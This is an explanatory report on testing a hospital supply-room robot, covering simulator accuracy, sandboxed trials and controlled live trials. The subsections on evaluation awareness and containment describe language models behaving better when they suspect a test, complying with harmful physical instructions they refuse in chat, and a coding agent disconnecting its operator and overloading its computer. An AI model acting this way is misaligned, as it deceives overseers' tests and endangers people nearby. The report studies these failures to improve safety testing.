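Simulated success rates can be lower than real ones even when the two are closely correlated. *DREAM* (2026) compared three types of policy on two tasks, both on the robot and in a simulated reconstruction of the real scene. Pearson's r between simulated and real success was 0.98 for one task and 0.99 for the other, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0 for both. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in every case but one, where both rates were similarly low. Hickok recommends reading simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones, which suits SO-101 Bench but not results like these.

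*GSWorld* (2025) also found lower success rates in simulation than on real robots. Averaged over four tasks, one policy succeeded in 50% of real attempts and 41% of simulated ones, and another succeeded in 55% of real attempts and 43.5% of simulated ones. Ranawaka and colleagues also found cases where simulation underestimated real performance, including a policy that always succeeded on the robot but succeeded in only 34% of simulated runs.

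One possible explanation is that policies do best in the kind of environment they were trained in. Hickok's four learned policies had trained on simulated demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks, while the policies in *DREAM* and *GSWorld* had trained on real ones. An experiment with SimFoundry partly supports this explanation. Two policies trained on its simulated demonstrations succeeded 51% and 61% of the time in simulation, but 45% and 46% of the time on the robot. However, a version without that training also did slightly better in simulation, at 30% against 28%, so the source of the training data can't explain everything.

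If the explanation is right, a simulated score for the supply-room robot is more likely to be too low than too high, because the robot's policy learned from recordings of a real arm. But a detail like the weight of the tote could easily make it too high instead.

*X2Real* (2026) shows how a small simulation error can make a simulated score far too low. The researchers tested one policy, trained without any simulated data, on a range of tasks. On general tasks, the policy could make up for the simulator's errors by trying again. It completed one such task every time in reality and 80% of the time in simulation, though it behaved differently in the two settings. On tasks that needed precision, a failed first try did too much damage for a second to work. The policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of trials on the real robot and in none in simulation.

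A vendor who screened policies with that simulator would have rejected one that worked. A score of zero is therefore a reason to watch some of the failed runs before drawing conclusions, especially since a bug in the benchmark's code can also produce a zero.

Subtracting other policies' average gap between simulated and real success rates from a policy's simulated rate can give a poor prediction of its real rate. If an engineer does this for each of the five SO-101 Bench policies, using the average gap of the other four, the prediction for the agent is only 1 percentage point off. But it is 13 points too high for GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, and 15 points too low for MolmoAct2, whose predicted rate is nearly zero and real rate is 16%. These predictions also require results from other policies tested on the same robot, table and layouts, which the vendor of a newly integrated robot is unlikely to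 have.

### SIMPLER and its re-test

SIMPLER shows how much agreement can depend on the set-up. Li, Hsu and colleagues tested six policies on three kinds of task with a Google robot. After matching the simulator's appearance to the real scenes, they got an average r of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. Replay, which measured the error between the policies' commands and recorded ones, did much worse on the same policies, with an r of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

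The choice of policies probably made the test easier. Three of the six were versions of one policy, saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Almost any working simulator should score a finished policy above a barely trained one. Including such extremes is reasonable when checking that a simulator works at all, but a vendor usually wants to choose between two decent versions, which is harder.

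*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) re-tested SIMPLER along with two other simulators. The researchers compared five vision-language-action (VLA) models, policies that turn images and a written instruction into movements, on up to nine tabletop tasks. They ran 1,115 real rollouts and 11,800 simulated ones, varying the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and, where the simulator allowed it, the objects. The table gives averages over these kinds of change.

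| Simulator | Spearman's ρ | Range of ρ across kinds of change | Pearson's r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

This doesn't refute the 2024 result, because the test used newer policies, a different make of arm, and tasks the researchers had built or chosen to match across all the platforms. But it does show that SIMPLER's earlier figures can't be carried over to new policies on another robot. *PolaRiS* (2025), which presents a competing simulator, likewise argues that SIMPLER's scores don't track real performance well for recent general-purpose policies.

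The re-test gave each policy only five real rollouts per task and kind of change, or about 45 per kind of change when all nine tasks are pooled. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error with 45 rollouts is about 15 percentage points either way, so the real rankings may be partly wrong. Five policies are also very few for a rank correlation. A simulator that ranked them at random would reach a ρ of 0.4 about once in four tries and 0.7 about once in nine. The researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

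When the researchers changed the wording of the instructions, VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one exactly. When they changed the appearance of the scene, its ranking had no correlation with the real one. The simulator and policies were the same in both cases, so a statement like "this simulator has a correlation of 0.58" isn't very useful without the test conditions. *X2Real* reports a similar difference across tasks for one policy. The correlation (r) was 0.96 for general tasks and fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included.

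REALM best predicted which changes would reduce performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by changes in layout, then wording, while changes in appearance hardly mattered. REALM reproduced that order. VLA-Arena made layout changes look worse than unfamiliar objects, and SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects. For the hospital, this kind of agreement could be more useful than a correct ranking of policies, since it indicates whether new packaging or rearranged shelves are the greater concern.

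### How the scene is built

PolaRiS builds its scenes by Gaussian splatting, which turns photographs into a realistic three-dimensional picture made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Its developers report strong agreement with results from real robots, including for policies that use a wrist camera. But when Ranawaka and colleagues ran PolaRiS on their own tasks, they found an average correlation (r) more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's 0.911, or about 0.32 at most.

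However, the two teams used the simulator differently. The PolaRiS procedure first trains each policy briefly on simulated data to adapt it to the simulator's visual appearance. Ranawaka and colleagues skipped this step for both systems. Their comparison is fair for testing unmodified policies, but it doesn't show that PolaRiS fails when used as intended. SimFoundry's average also rests on small groups of policies. Four of its seven tasks used unmodified general-purpose policies, but the three harder tasks compared only three types of policy, and a random ranking of three policies is correct one time in six.

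In the independent re-test, briefly training the policies in the simulator made REALM's scores better predictors of real ones, raising its average ρ from 0.70 to 0.875 and halving its MMRV. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was worse at showing which changes would hurt the policies' performance than it was with no training, perhaps because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

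The extra training in this method gives the policy different weights from the one that will run on the robot. The test therefore compares two related policies, one in the simulator and one on the robot, and the vendor has to assume that the extra training changed nothing important except the policy's familiarity with the simulator. That may be acceptable for choosing between designs, but it is much weaker evidence about the exact software the hospital will receive.

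Building the scene carefully can make simulated scores much better predictors of real ones. Hickok cites a study of ten test conditions in which simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.90 when people had built the objects and scene deliberately, but 0.51 with a default automatic reconstruction. Improving only part of a scene can make predictions worse. When Li, Hsu and colleagues put a real photograph behind their simulated cabinet and repainted the drawers but not the arm, the MMRV rose from 0.087 to 0.142. It fell to 0.050 once they repainted the arm too. They suspect that policies cope badly with scenes whose parts don't match, though the comparison covered only three policies.

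Some changes leave the agreement between simulated and real scores intact. Li, Hsu and colleagues repeated part of their work with a different physics simulator and again found a strong correlation. In the re-test, the researchers replaced a banana in one of the REALM tasks with a carrot, a cucumber and three other objects, and the success rates changed but the ranking of the policies did not. Good agreement therefore probably carries over to small changes, but it would be risky to assume the same for a new arm, a new family of policies or a task that needs more precision.

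The supply-room vendor may have excellent figures for a simulated copy of its workshop, but the hospital has different shelving and lighting, and bags of saline that the copy may not include. Before relying on a simulation of the supply room, the vendor should check it against at least some physical fetches there.

### Simulators made of video

Some newer simulators use a neural network in place of equations of motion. The network learns from videos of robots at work and the commands those robots received. Given the latest camera images and the policy's next commands, it generates the images the cameras should show next. The policy then chooses its next commands from those images, which closes the loop.

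The network can learn the effects of cardboard's friction or a saline bag's sag from the videos, so nobody has to work them out. But it can also generate physically impossible events, and small errors in one generated image feed into the next. If the simulator produces only images, with no record of where the box is, a person or another model has to determine from the images whether the robot succeeded.

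*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four policies, saved at various stages of training, on pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping up a pile. Rope and loose piles are hard to model in ordinary simulators. The simulated and real scores had strong positive correlations, although the scores themselves differed. All the starting positions came from the range covered by the network's training data, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would work in an unfamiliar room.

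In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used Google's video model Veo to predict how often robot policies would succeed. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. A correlation for a single policy must be computed across tasks or conditions, so this is evidence that Veo can be used to predict which ones will be harder for that policy. For *RoboWorld*, another learned video simulator, the reported correlation across eight policies was 0.989, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

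However, Hickok cites a finding that released models often predict success for attempts that verifiably failed. In the supply room, for example, the robot's fingers might miss a box by a centimetre while the generated video shows the box rising with them. A likely cause is that training videos mostly show successful demonstrations, in which closed fingers nearly always hold something.

Simulated scores can correlate highly with real ones even when the simulator reports false successes. Suppose a video model shows 40% of all failures as successes, whichever policy is running. A policy that succeeds in 20% of real trials would score 52%, and one that succeeds in 80% would score 88%. With enough runs, plotting simulated scores against real ones would give a straight line, with a perfect r and a perfect ranking, even though the weaker policy's simulated success rate would be more than twice its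 real one.

This kind of error is most harmful when someone wants to learn how a robot fails. A video of the box rising by itself hides the missed grasp, and might also hide the arm hitting the shelf. A vendor who uses such a simulator should therefore give it the commands from known failures and count how often the generated video shows them as failures.

### One new robot

Most of the correlations above compare several policies. The hospital has only one robot, and one pair of scores is not enough to calculate a correlation. Even if a simulator ranks policies perfectly, the hospital can't learn from that ranking whether the robot it has bought will succeed often enough.

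*ReSkill* reports results for a single robot program, which succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated runs (90%) and 62 of 80 real ones (78%). If we treat the two sets of runs as separate samples, the simulated rate was too high by between 1 and 24 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The program did reasonably well in both settings, but nobody could have predicted the size of the drop from the simulated result.

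The supply-room software succeeded in 480 of 500 simulated fetches, or 96%. If the gap between simulated and real success rates were as large as the worst one on SO-101 Bench, the real rate would be 65%. If the simulator underestimated real performance, as in *DREAM*, the real rate could be close to 100%. Running another 5,000 simulated fetches would narrow the margin of error around 96% but not the range from 65% to 100%, because that uncertainty comes from the simulator.

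For a single robot, it is more useful to know whether simulation predicts which conditions are difficult. Hickok compared two policies of the same design, one trained and tested on the real arm and the other trained and tested in simulation. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, their success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a rank correlation of 0.74. With familiar objects, most of both policies' failures came from imprecise placing, and with entirely new types of object, most came from choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp it. But the two policies had the same outcome in only 66% of individual episodes, partly because they were trained separately and the objects were not in identical positions.

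If most of the 20 failed fetches in the supply-room simulation involve boxes at the back of the top shelf, the vendor should include plenty of boxes there in physical trials. To estimate the real success rate, the vendor could copy a few dozen of the simulated layouts on the actual shelves, run the same software and compare the results layout by layout. A statistical method called SureSim can combine paired results like these with a much larger number of simulated runs. Without the physical fetches, the vendor couldn't tell whether the simulated 96% is too high or too low.

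## What a sandboxed trial contains and what it removes

The vendor needs physical fetches to check the simulated 96%, and the first ones should happen where a mistake can't hurt anyone. Engineers make a sandbox safe by removing whatever would let the robot do harm, such as speed, people or breakable stock. This also limits what they can learn, because some failures happen only when those things are present.

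### How engineers contain a robot

A fence or a closed course keeps people out of the robot's reach, which works well unless the task involves people. *Robot-assisted Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (Robo-TMS)* (2025), a review of robots that stimulate a patient's brain with magnetic pulses, points out that the patient has to stay within the robot's workspace. Engineers can also fence off areas in software. In *JARVIS* (2026), a system that builds and tests circuit boards, a robot arm has to stay out of a box around each machine. It may enter the space of the printer's moving bridge only while the printer reports that its carriage is in the right position, so the printer is protected only if that report is correct.

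A tether, such as a strap or an overhead line, limits how far a robot can roll or fall. It is most useful for machines that can topple, such as walking robots. If the tether also carries power and data, the trial can't reveal a weak battery or a poor wireless connection.

Limits on speed and force reduce the damage from any collision. *Safety-aware Goal-oriented Semantic Sensing, Communication, and Control for Robotics* (2026) gives two speed limits from ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks. A machine that can't detect people may travel at up to 0.3 metres per second, and the limit is 1.2 metres per second when there are obstacles within half a metre to the side. Springy joints that absorb shocks can limit force mechanically, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) describes. Software can also limit force. For example, the arm in *Learning to Assemble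 the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) stops when it meets an outside force above 5 newtons, roughly the weight of a half-litre bottle of water. But *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that very cautious limits on speed and distance can rule out useful contact, such as helping a patient to stand.

A sandboxed trial replaces people with dummies and dangerous objects with harmless ones. The vendor might use a mannequin in place of the nurse and plastic vials in place of glass ones. Nobody gets hurt if the robot drops a plastic vial, but plastic weighs less than glass and slips differently.

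An emergency stop halts the robot after a person or sensor detects a problem. The Soma cube arm has four kinds: a button that cuts the power, a software command, a spoken word and an automatic trigger. In the *JARVIS* laboratory, every new motion first runs at reduced speed, and a person stands beside the stop button during every run. But an emergency stop can't prevent harm that happens before someone can react. The endoscope that Ng and colleagues tested, for example, typically lunged before most people could press a button.

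Restricting network access stops the robot's software from reaching the hospital's lifts, door locks and stock database, and stops outsiders from reaching the robot. It can also hide faults that depend on the hospital's own network. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, describe a talking robot that recommended books in a public library. An unstable network and background noise sometimes made it misunderstand visitors. A sandbox with a quiet room and a good connection would have hidden both problems.

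### When a clean record means little

A sandboxed trial is safe because it removes the conditions for harm. Some failures occur only under those conditions, and they are often the most serious ones because they involve speed, people or dangerous objects. A clean record in the sandbox is therefore weakest as evidence about these failures.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the supply-room robot has a fault that spoils one fetch in 50, whatever the speed. A robot with that fault would have about a 2% chance of completing 200 sandboxed fetches without a failure. If the robot does complete them, the engineer can lower that estimate from 10% to about 0.2%. But if the fault appears only above 0.5 metres per second and the sandbox limits speed to 0.3, the fault can't spoil any of the 200 fetches. The engineer's estimate should then stay at 10%, however many fetches the robot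 completes at that speed.

Real faults are rarely so clear-cut, and a braking fault shows why. A robot's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake, and a is how quickly it slows down. The Soma cube arm starts its emergency stop within 0.1 seconds and slows by at most 2 metres per second every second. Suppose the wheels of the supply-room robot brake with those values, and a worn brake halves a. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot stops in about 5 cm with good brakes and 7.5 cm with the worn one. At 1.2 metres per second, the distances are 48 cm and 84 cm.

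If the testers only note whether the robot stopped, they will probably miss the extra 2 cm at low speed. If they measure the stopping distance, they will find that it is over 40% too long, and they can work out what that means at full speed. But with the speed limited to 0.3 metres per second, no measurement would show a fault such as wheels that grip the floor when the robot brakes gently but slide when it brakes hard.

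A dummy can hide faults in how the robot detects people. The robot's cameras can take dozens of pictures of a dummy standing still beside the shelf before the arm comes near. A nurse who has just found the right box may step backwards without looking and cover 50 cm in half a second. If the detector needs several images to recognise a person from behind, the robot could pass every test with the dummy and still hit the nurse. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, describes how Huck and colleagues used simulation to search for unexpected human actions that lead to a hazard. The vendor could run such a search and then move the dummy in the ways that proved dangerous.

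The people at a trial can hide faults as well. Suppose the arm would hit a person or a trolley in one fetch in 100 if nobody stepped in, and an attentive observer presses the stop button in time to prevent 19 out of 20 of these collisions. The robot has an 86% chance of completing 300 fetches without a collision with the observer there, and a 5% chance without. Six months later, the observer has gone and the nurses no longer look up when the robot comes in. The trial can still reveal the problem if its report gives the number of stops, which should be about three, as well as the number of collisions.

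### Putting the hazards back

Engineers can reproduce many hazards without exposing anyone to them. Memmesheimer and colleagues spent three years testing three robots: the one in the library, one that collects litter in parks and one that sweeps a pedestrian underpass. They ran the first practical tests in a laboratory or a closed-off area and later ones in public.

The litter robot normally travels at 0.3 metres per second. To find out what would happen if it hit someone's leg, the panel of experts drove it into devices that measure force and give way like parts of the body. They also noticed that the robot moved faster under remote control, and that its impact force then exceeded the acceptable level. They would have missed this if they had tested only the autonomous mode.

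A simple model helps to explain why speed matters so much. Treat the robot as a mass m moving at speed v and the leg as a spring of stiffness k. The spring stops the robot when it has absorbed all the energy of motion, so ½mv² = ½kx², where x is how far the leg gives way. The peak force is then

F = kx = v√(mk)

Doubling the speed doubles the peak force, so a measurement at low speed gives a rough prediction for higher speeds, as long as the motors don't keep pushing after contact. Peak force also depends on stiffness, which is a reason to measure with several devices, as the panel did. But bone and muscle don't behave like ideal springs, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* stresses that any guarantee based on force limits depends on the models of contact and injury behind it.

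For the camera tests, the panel built stand-ins for things the robot might meet in a park. A cloth-covered shape about a metre tall represented a standing five-year-old, and a shorter, wider cylinder represented the same child squatting. A thin chrome pipe represented the leg of a charcoal grill, which the robot might knock over, scattering hot embers. The robot detected the objects in most cases, but its camera missed the pipe in at least one test, so the panel found a weakness in the camera without the danger of a lit grill. The panel did not use the camera tests to decide whether the robot was safe, because only the bumper counted as a safety device.

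The underpass robot passed its safety tests, stopping for a black test cylinder, at the edge of a staircase and when someone pressed the emergency stop. The panel left broken glass out of the first cleaning test and added it later, in the open underpass, where the robot handled it. The robot had cleaned up all ten spills in the closed-off area, but in the later test it spread the coffee around. Each test was a single run, so the setting may not explain the difference. Still, the result shows that testers can't assume the item they left out for safety is the one that will cause problems.

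The litter robot also ran into problems that its first test, on artificial grass over concrete, had left out unintentionally. In a park in Munich, bottle caps sank into the grass where the robot couldn't suck them up, and it missed other litter because it steered around people. It collected 16 of the 23 items that the panel had put out. On a patch of gravel with no people around, it collected all 15. Both the surface and the presence of people differed between those two runs, so the panel could not separate their effects from the totals alone and had to watch where the robot missed items.

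Engineers can find the cause of a new failure more easily if they restore one condition at a time. The supply-room vendor could first run the robot at full speed with nobody inside the fence, and then at low speed with people present. Neither test would reveal a detector that is fast enough at low speed but too slow at full speed. To check for that fault, the vendor could pull a dummy across the robot's path while the robot runs at full speed. The vendor could then bring back real glass vials, with everyone outside the fence. Some conditions, such as a tired nurse who no longer pays attention to the robot, are hard to restore safely in any order.

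Even a public trial can leave some containment in place. In the underpass, many pedestrians kept away from the robot, partly because the panel had marked out the robot's working area. The panel also didn't repeat its safety tests in public, reasoning that the robots had not changed. That reason is weak, because Memmesheimer and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that developers kept working on the robots throughout the project and that nobody systematically recorded the software versions. The ground had also changed. The impact test results should carry over to a new site if the robot's weight and speed stay the same, but its stopping distance on wet grass could be quite different from that on a synthetic lawn.

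### Robots that might recognise a test

Some robots now take their commands from a general-purpose language model, which might recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Most research on this concerns models that answer questions or operate software. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) cites several studies in which language models frequently recognised evaluations, including one by Apollo Research and OpenAI from September 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists some of the clues that earlier researchers identified, such as words typical of evaluations, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a model was misaligned, because the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test.

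Alt's own experiment used simulated robots. Alt gave six models eleven household and laboratory tasks, each with a harmless-sounding instruction and a hazard in the scene. In one, the only free place to put a knife was a child's toy box. The models either gave a single answer or plan, or controlled a simulated arm step by step. In early versions, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary jobs before each hazard. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it still showed suspicion in 19% of the episodes with a single answer or plan and 6% of the step-by-step ones.

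Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Alt concludes that if this holds more widely, tests in simulation will make robots look safer than they are. But suspicion may not have caused the whole difference. The model acted unsafely in 2% of episodes when it only answered a chat question and 80% when it controlled the simulated arm. Suspicion was more common in the chat episodes, where models were safer anyway, so pooling the two kinds would produce a gap even if suspicion had no effect.

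A model that suspects it is being tested isn't always more careful. In one episode, DeepSeek described the situation in its reasoning as "a simulated eval", but guessed that it was probably expected to follow the instruction. It then poured bleach into hydrochloric acid, which would release chlorine gas in a real laboratory. Counting such remarks can also miss cases where evaluation awareness affects behavior. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), what a model learned about evaluations during training may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions a test.

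In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a physical two-armed robot. They gave the models harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 72% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they directed the gripper in simulation and 18% of 612 trials on the real robot. The close match between simulation and the real robot suggests that simulation can be a reasonable way to test whether a model refuses. But Sun and colleagues didn't compare either test with ordinary use, and they point out that the refusal rate there may be even lower if models recognise evaluations.

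The props can also affect the result. In one task, the models were told to stab the thing that wasn't the bread, and the other object on the table was a baby doll. The models refused in 70 of 118 trials. They refused before moving in 69 of those, and 35 of the 69 refusals were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. A more obviously fake doll might have led to fewer refusals. Two other models misidentified the doll, in some cases as a bag of pink food, and a real baby that moves and cries might have been harder to mistake. These trials can't show how often the models would refuse to harm a real child, and no ethical experiment could measure that directly.

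A robot can also appear safe in a sandbox because it is clumsy. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a cheap arm at a quarter of its speed and gave it 15 harmful instructions, five for each of three tasks. The model refused all 15 when Grover showed it the pictures from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, but it attempted all of them when it controlled the arm. It succeeded four times, because the arm often failed to grasp or place the object.

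The model tried five times to put a knife into a toy basket and never succeeded. A report that counted only completed harm would record none for that task, though the same model could succeed with a better gripper. The hospital should therefore ask how often a robot attempted something dangerous as well as how often it succeeded. Grover's instructions to the model also mentioned that a scorer would judge success, which is a fairly strong hint that it was being tested, yet the model never refused.

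The supply-room robot's policy learned from recordings of people steering an arm, so it is unlikely to reason about tests. It can still behave differently in a sandbox, because padded boxes and an empty room look different from real working conditions. Octo-Base, for example, did much worse when the simulated arm had the wrong colours.

### Containment also needs testing

Programmers usually contain untrusted software through *process isolation*. They run it in a closed-off part of a computer, where it can open only certain files, start only certain programs and contact only certain addresses. Isolation is useful for robots too. Li and colleagues mention a trial run in which a coding agent that wrote robot programs disconnected its operator and overloaded the computer it ran on by starting too many processes.

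But process isolation can't contain what the robot does physically. The software has to send commands to the motors for the robot to move. A command to swing the arm 40 cm to the left uses a permitted address and format, so the sandbox lets it through whether the space is empty or a nurse is standing there. Retrying a failed grasp on hardware also adds risk, because each attempt is another movement near people. In simulation, an agent can retry a hundred times without hurting anyone.

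Li and colleagues argue for enforcing limits at the point where commands reach the robot. They describe a study in which a language model controlled simulated drones through a server that checked every command. In 110 trials designed to send a drone out of its permitted zone, the model declined 48 commands and the server blocked the other 62, so no drone left the zone. Without the server, the model would have broken the rule in more than half of the trials. A vendor who reports that a robot never left its permitted area should therefore also have to report how often the safety controller stepped in.

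The limits can fail. In 2026 several AI laboratories found that software tests they had thought were isolated had reached real systems. Those tests did not involve robots, but a robot's sandbox depends on similar assumptions. The supply-room vendor assumes that the speed limit applies in every mode, that the robot can't contact the hospital's lifts and that the stop button works with a full load. The litter robot's faster remote-control mode shows how easily one of these assumptions can be wrong.

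Before the first sandboxed fetch, the vendor should try to break each limit. Engineers can command a speed above the maximum in every mode, order the arm across its boundary, try to contact the lift system from the robot's computer, and disconnect the network in the middle of a movement. They can start on a hardware-in-the-loop rig and, once it has blocked every forbidden command, move on to the physical robot with nobody inside the fence. They need to repeat these checks after a software update, because the new version may have added a mode that bypasses the limits.

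## How a controlled live trial is designed

Once tests have shown that the supply-room robot stays within its limits, the hospital can let it fetch real supplies under supervision. Suppose the vendor offers two versions of the policy. The older one was trained in the workshop, and the newer one was also trained on recordings made in the hospital. If an engineer ran each version for an afternoon and compared the scores, the difference might come from the light, the boxes or the engineer's preference for one version. In a *controlled trial*, the testers set the conditions so that such influences affect both versions equally or not at all.

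The hospital could borrow from several published protocols. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compared policies first trained on hundreds of tasks with policies trained on a single task. The team ran 1,800 physical rollouts on two-armed robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities made 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies.

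*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the human work with trained models that reset the scene and judge the result. One robot ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours, and a person had to step in only three times. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reports 2,518 rollouts of seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks with cheap robot arms. It is especially useful here because it lists the factors it did not control.

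### The claim and the scoring rules

The testers write down the claim before the first run. The hospital's main claim might be that the newer version delivers any of 40 listed items within two minutes, without help, in at least 90% of requests. It would apply on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with the lights on and at most two people in the room. A second claim might be that the newer version succeeds more often than the older one. Stating the operating conditions in advance stops the vendor and others from explaining failures away, for example by deciding afterwards that torn boxes don't count.

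How hard the tasks should be depends on whether a trial compares policies or measures a success rate. The TRI team aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. When they tested unfamiliar conditions, they chose ones that were easy to set up and avoided ones where most attempts would fail. This is sensible for comparing training methods, but the team warns that absolute success rates depend heavily on how hard the task is. To test the 90% claim, the hospital has to try the robot on requests as they arrive, without selecting them by difficulty.

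It also needs rules for scoring each fetch:

| Entry in the record | Rule for the supply room |
|---|---|
| Success | The right item is in the tote, undamaged, within two minutes, and nobody helped |
| Failure | Any other result, including a run that the observer stopped |
| Help | Someone touches the robot, restarts it or moves an object out of its way |
| Harm event | The robot touches a person, moves faster than 25 cm per second within a metre of one, or drops or damages stock |

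A harm event goes into the record whether or not the fetch succeeded.

The rules for what counts as success can change a score a good deal. Zhou and colleagues counted a drawer as open once it had moved 1.5 cm, and a cloth as folded if the robot got at least a quarter of the way. Stricter rules would give the same robot a lower success rate. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, the operator could label a completed task "suboptimal" if the finish was poor. Counting those runs as successes raised the best policy's success rate from 47.6% to 51.5% and reversed the order of two weaker policies with nearly equal scores.

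The time limit also affects the measured success rate. When the TRI team's robots had to turn a mug the right way up, they succeeded more often on hardware than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, but human operators decided when to end the physical runs. When the team cut those runs off at the simulator's limit, the hardware success rate fell to a similarly low level. An operator without a fixed limit could therefore raise a favoured policy's score by waiting a little longer before ending its runs. *ArmnetBench* had no fixed time limits and acknowledges that this may have affected the failure rates.

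Scoring each step as well as the final result helps with longer tasks. The TRI evaluators answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple and whether it had dropped it. If one version of the hospital's policy drops the box beside the tote and the other never finds the shelf, both score zero on the final result, but they need different fixes.

### Starting states and resets

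The two versions can't attempt exactly the same real request, because after one delivers a bag of saline, the other can't fetch that bag for the same nurse. The hospital could therefore split its trial into two parts. Before the day shift, both versions would attempt the same 60 staged shelf layouts. During the day, a computer would pick one version at random for each real request. The staged fetches allow a closer comparison, and the real ones give a better estimate of how often the robot succeeds in use.

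For the staged fetches, a random number generator should choose the items and their positions, giving more weight to items that nurses request often. This prevents the testers from choosing layouts that the robot handles well. Even an operator who tries to place a box at random may avoid awkward corners.

In the Toyota study, the starting states for tasks that also existed in simulation came from the simulator. For the other tasks, the person who had recorded the training demonstrations made up new starting states. That person knew what the robot had practised, so the new scenes may resemble the training scenes more than someone else's would. All the policies faced the same scenes, so this is more of a problem for the success rates than for the comparison between policies.

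The *ArmnetBench* operator moved the objects by hand before each rollout but didn't match the positions across policies or record them. With about 30 rollouts per policy and task, one policy may have had easier placements than another, and nobody can check this afterwards.

After each staged fetch, someone has to restore the layout for the other version. The TRI evaluators used a screen that overlaid the desired scene on the live camera image, and moved the objects until the two matched. Without such an aid, a box that started crooked at the back of the shelf can easily end up straight and near the front, which gives the second version an easier task. The *ArmnetBench* team discarded two rollouts because of incorrect resets, but smaller errors could have gone unnoticed.

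AutoEval's robots reset their own scenes. For each task, the researchers trained a reset policy on about 100 demonstrations in which people steered the arm to put the objects back. A second model checks whether the reset worked and triggers another attempt if it didn't. This saves much labour, but trials can start only from states that the reset policy can produce. In a supply room, for example, a policy that can't reach behind other boxes might put every box back at the front of the shelf.

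A failed reset can also create a false success. In one AutoEval task, the robot has to put a plastic aubergine in a sink. If the reset leaves the aubergine there, the next run starts with the task already done. Zhou and colleagues analysed 50 runs of this task and found three that the system had wrongly counted as successes. They attributed these errors to failed resets.

Objects also wear down during a trial, as a carton of eye drops and the Velcro in the cable tasks did in *ArmnetBench*. The supply-room boxes will get soft corners after a few dozen grasps, so the testers should replace them on a schedule.

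### Baseline, order and blinding

The hospital needs a *baseline*, something to compare the newer version with. A score of 85% might be excellent in a week of overstuffed shelves, but the hospital can only tell by comparing it with another score from the same week. The older version is a good baseline because the hospital could keep using it. If the real alternative is a nurse walking to the supply room, the hospital should time some nurses too.

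The order of the runs needs as much care as the starting states. The TRI team grouped its runs into bundles, in which every policy attempted the same starting state once, in random order, before the evaluator moved on to the next state. That way, if the afternoon sun makes the boxes harder to see, it affects all the policies about equally.

In AutoEval, researchers tested one policy on opening a drawer nine times in a row, with 50 trials each time, over about 11 hours. The first seven scores stayed within about ten percentage points of their typical level. After about eight hours the scores got worse, which the researchers attribute to overheated motors. If they had tested one policy in the first eight hours and a second one after that, the second would have looked worse even if it was just as good. They now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

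*ArmnetBench* had a similar problem with its cameras. For every policy except MolmoAct 2, the front camera was misaligned on one of the three set-ups and one camera's picture was slightly blurry on another. Comparisons with MolmoAct 2 therefore partly reflect the difference in picture quality. MolmoAct 2 came second to last overall despite its better pictures, but the other policies might have scored higher with the same pictures. If the operator had alternated between all seven policies, the faults would have affected them about equally.

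Even when the versions alternate, the newer one may have to deal with boxes that the older one left crooked on the previous request. Resets prevent this in the staged fetches. During real requests, the mess affects both versions, which makes the older one look better than it is. The hospital could switch versions once a day and tidy the shelves in between, but it would then have fewer independent comparisons.

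*Blinding* means that the people who run and score the trial don't know which version is running. The evaluators in the Toyota study were blinded. In RoboArena, a central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only the network addresses of the computers that run them, which makes it hard for a university to favour its own policy. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs the policies one after the other from closely matched starting states. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains why.

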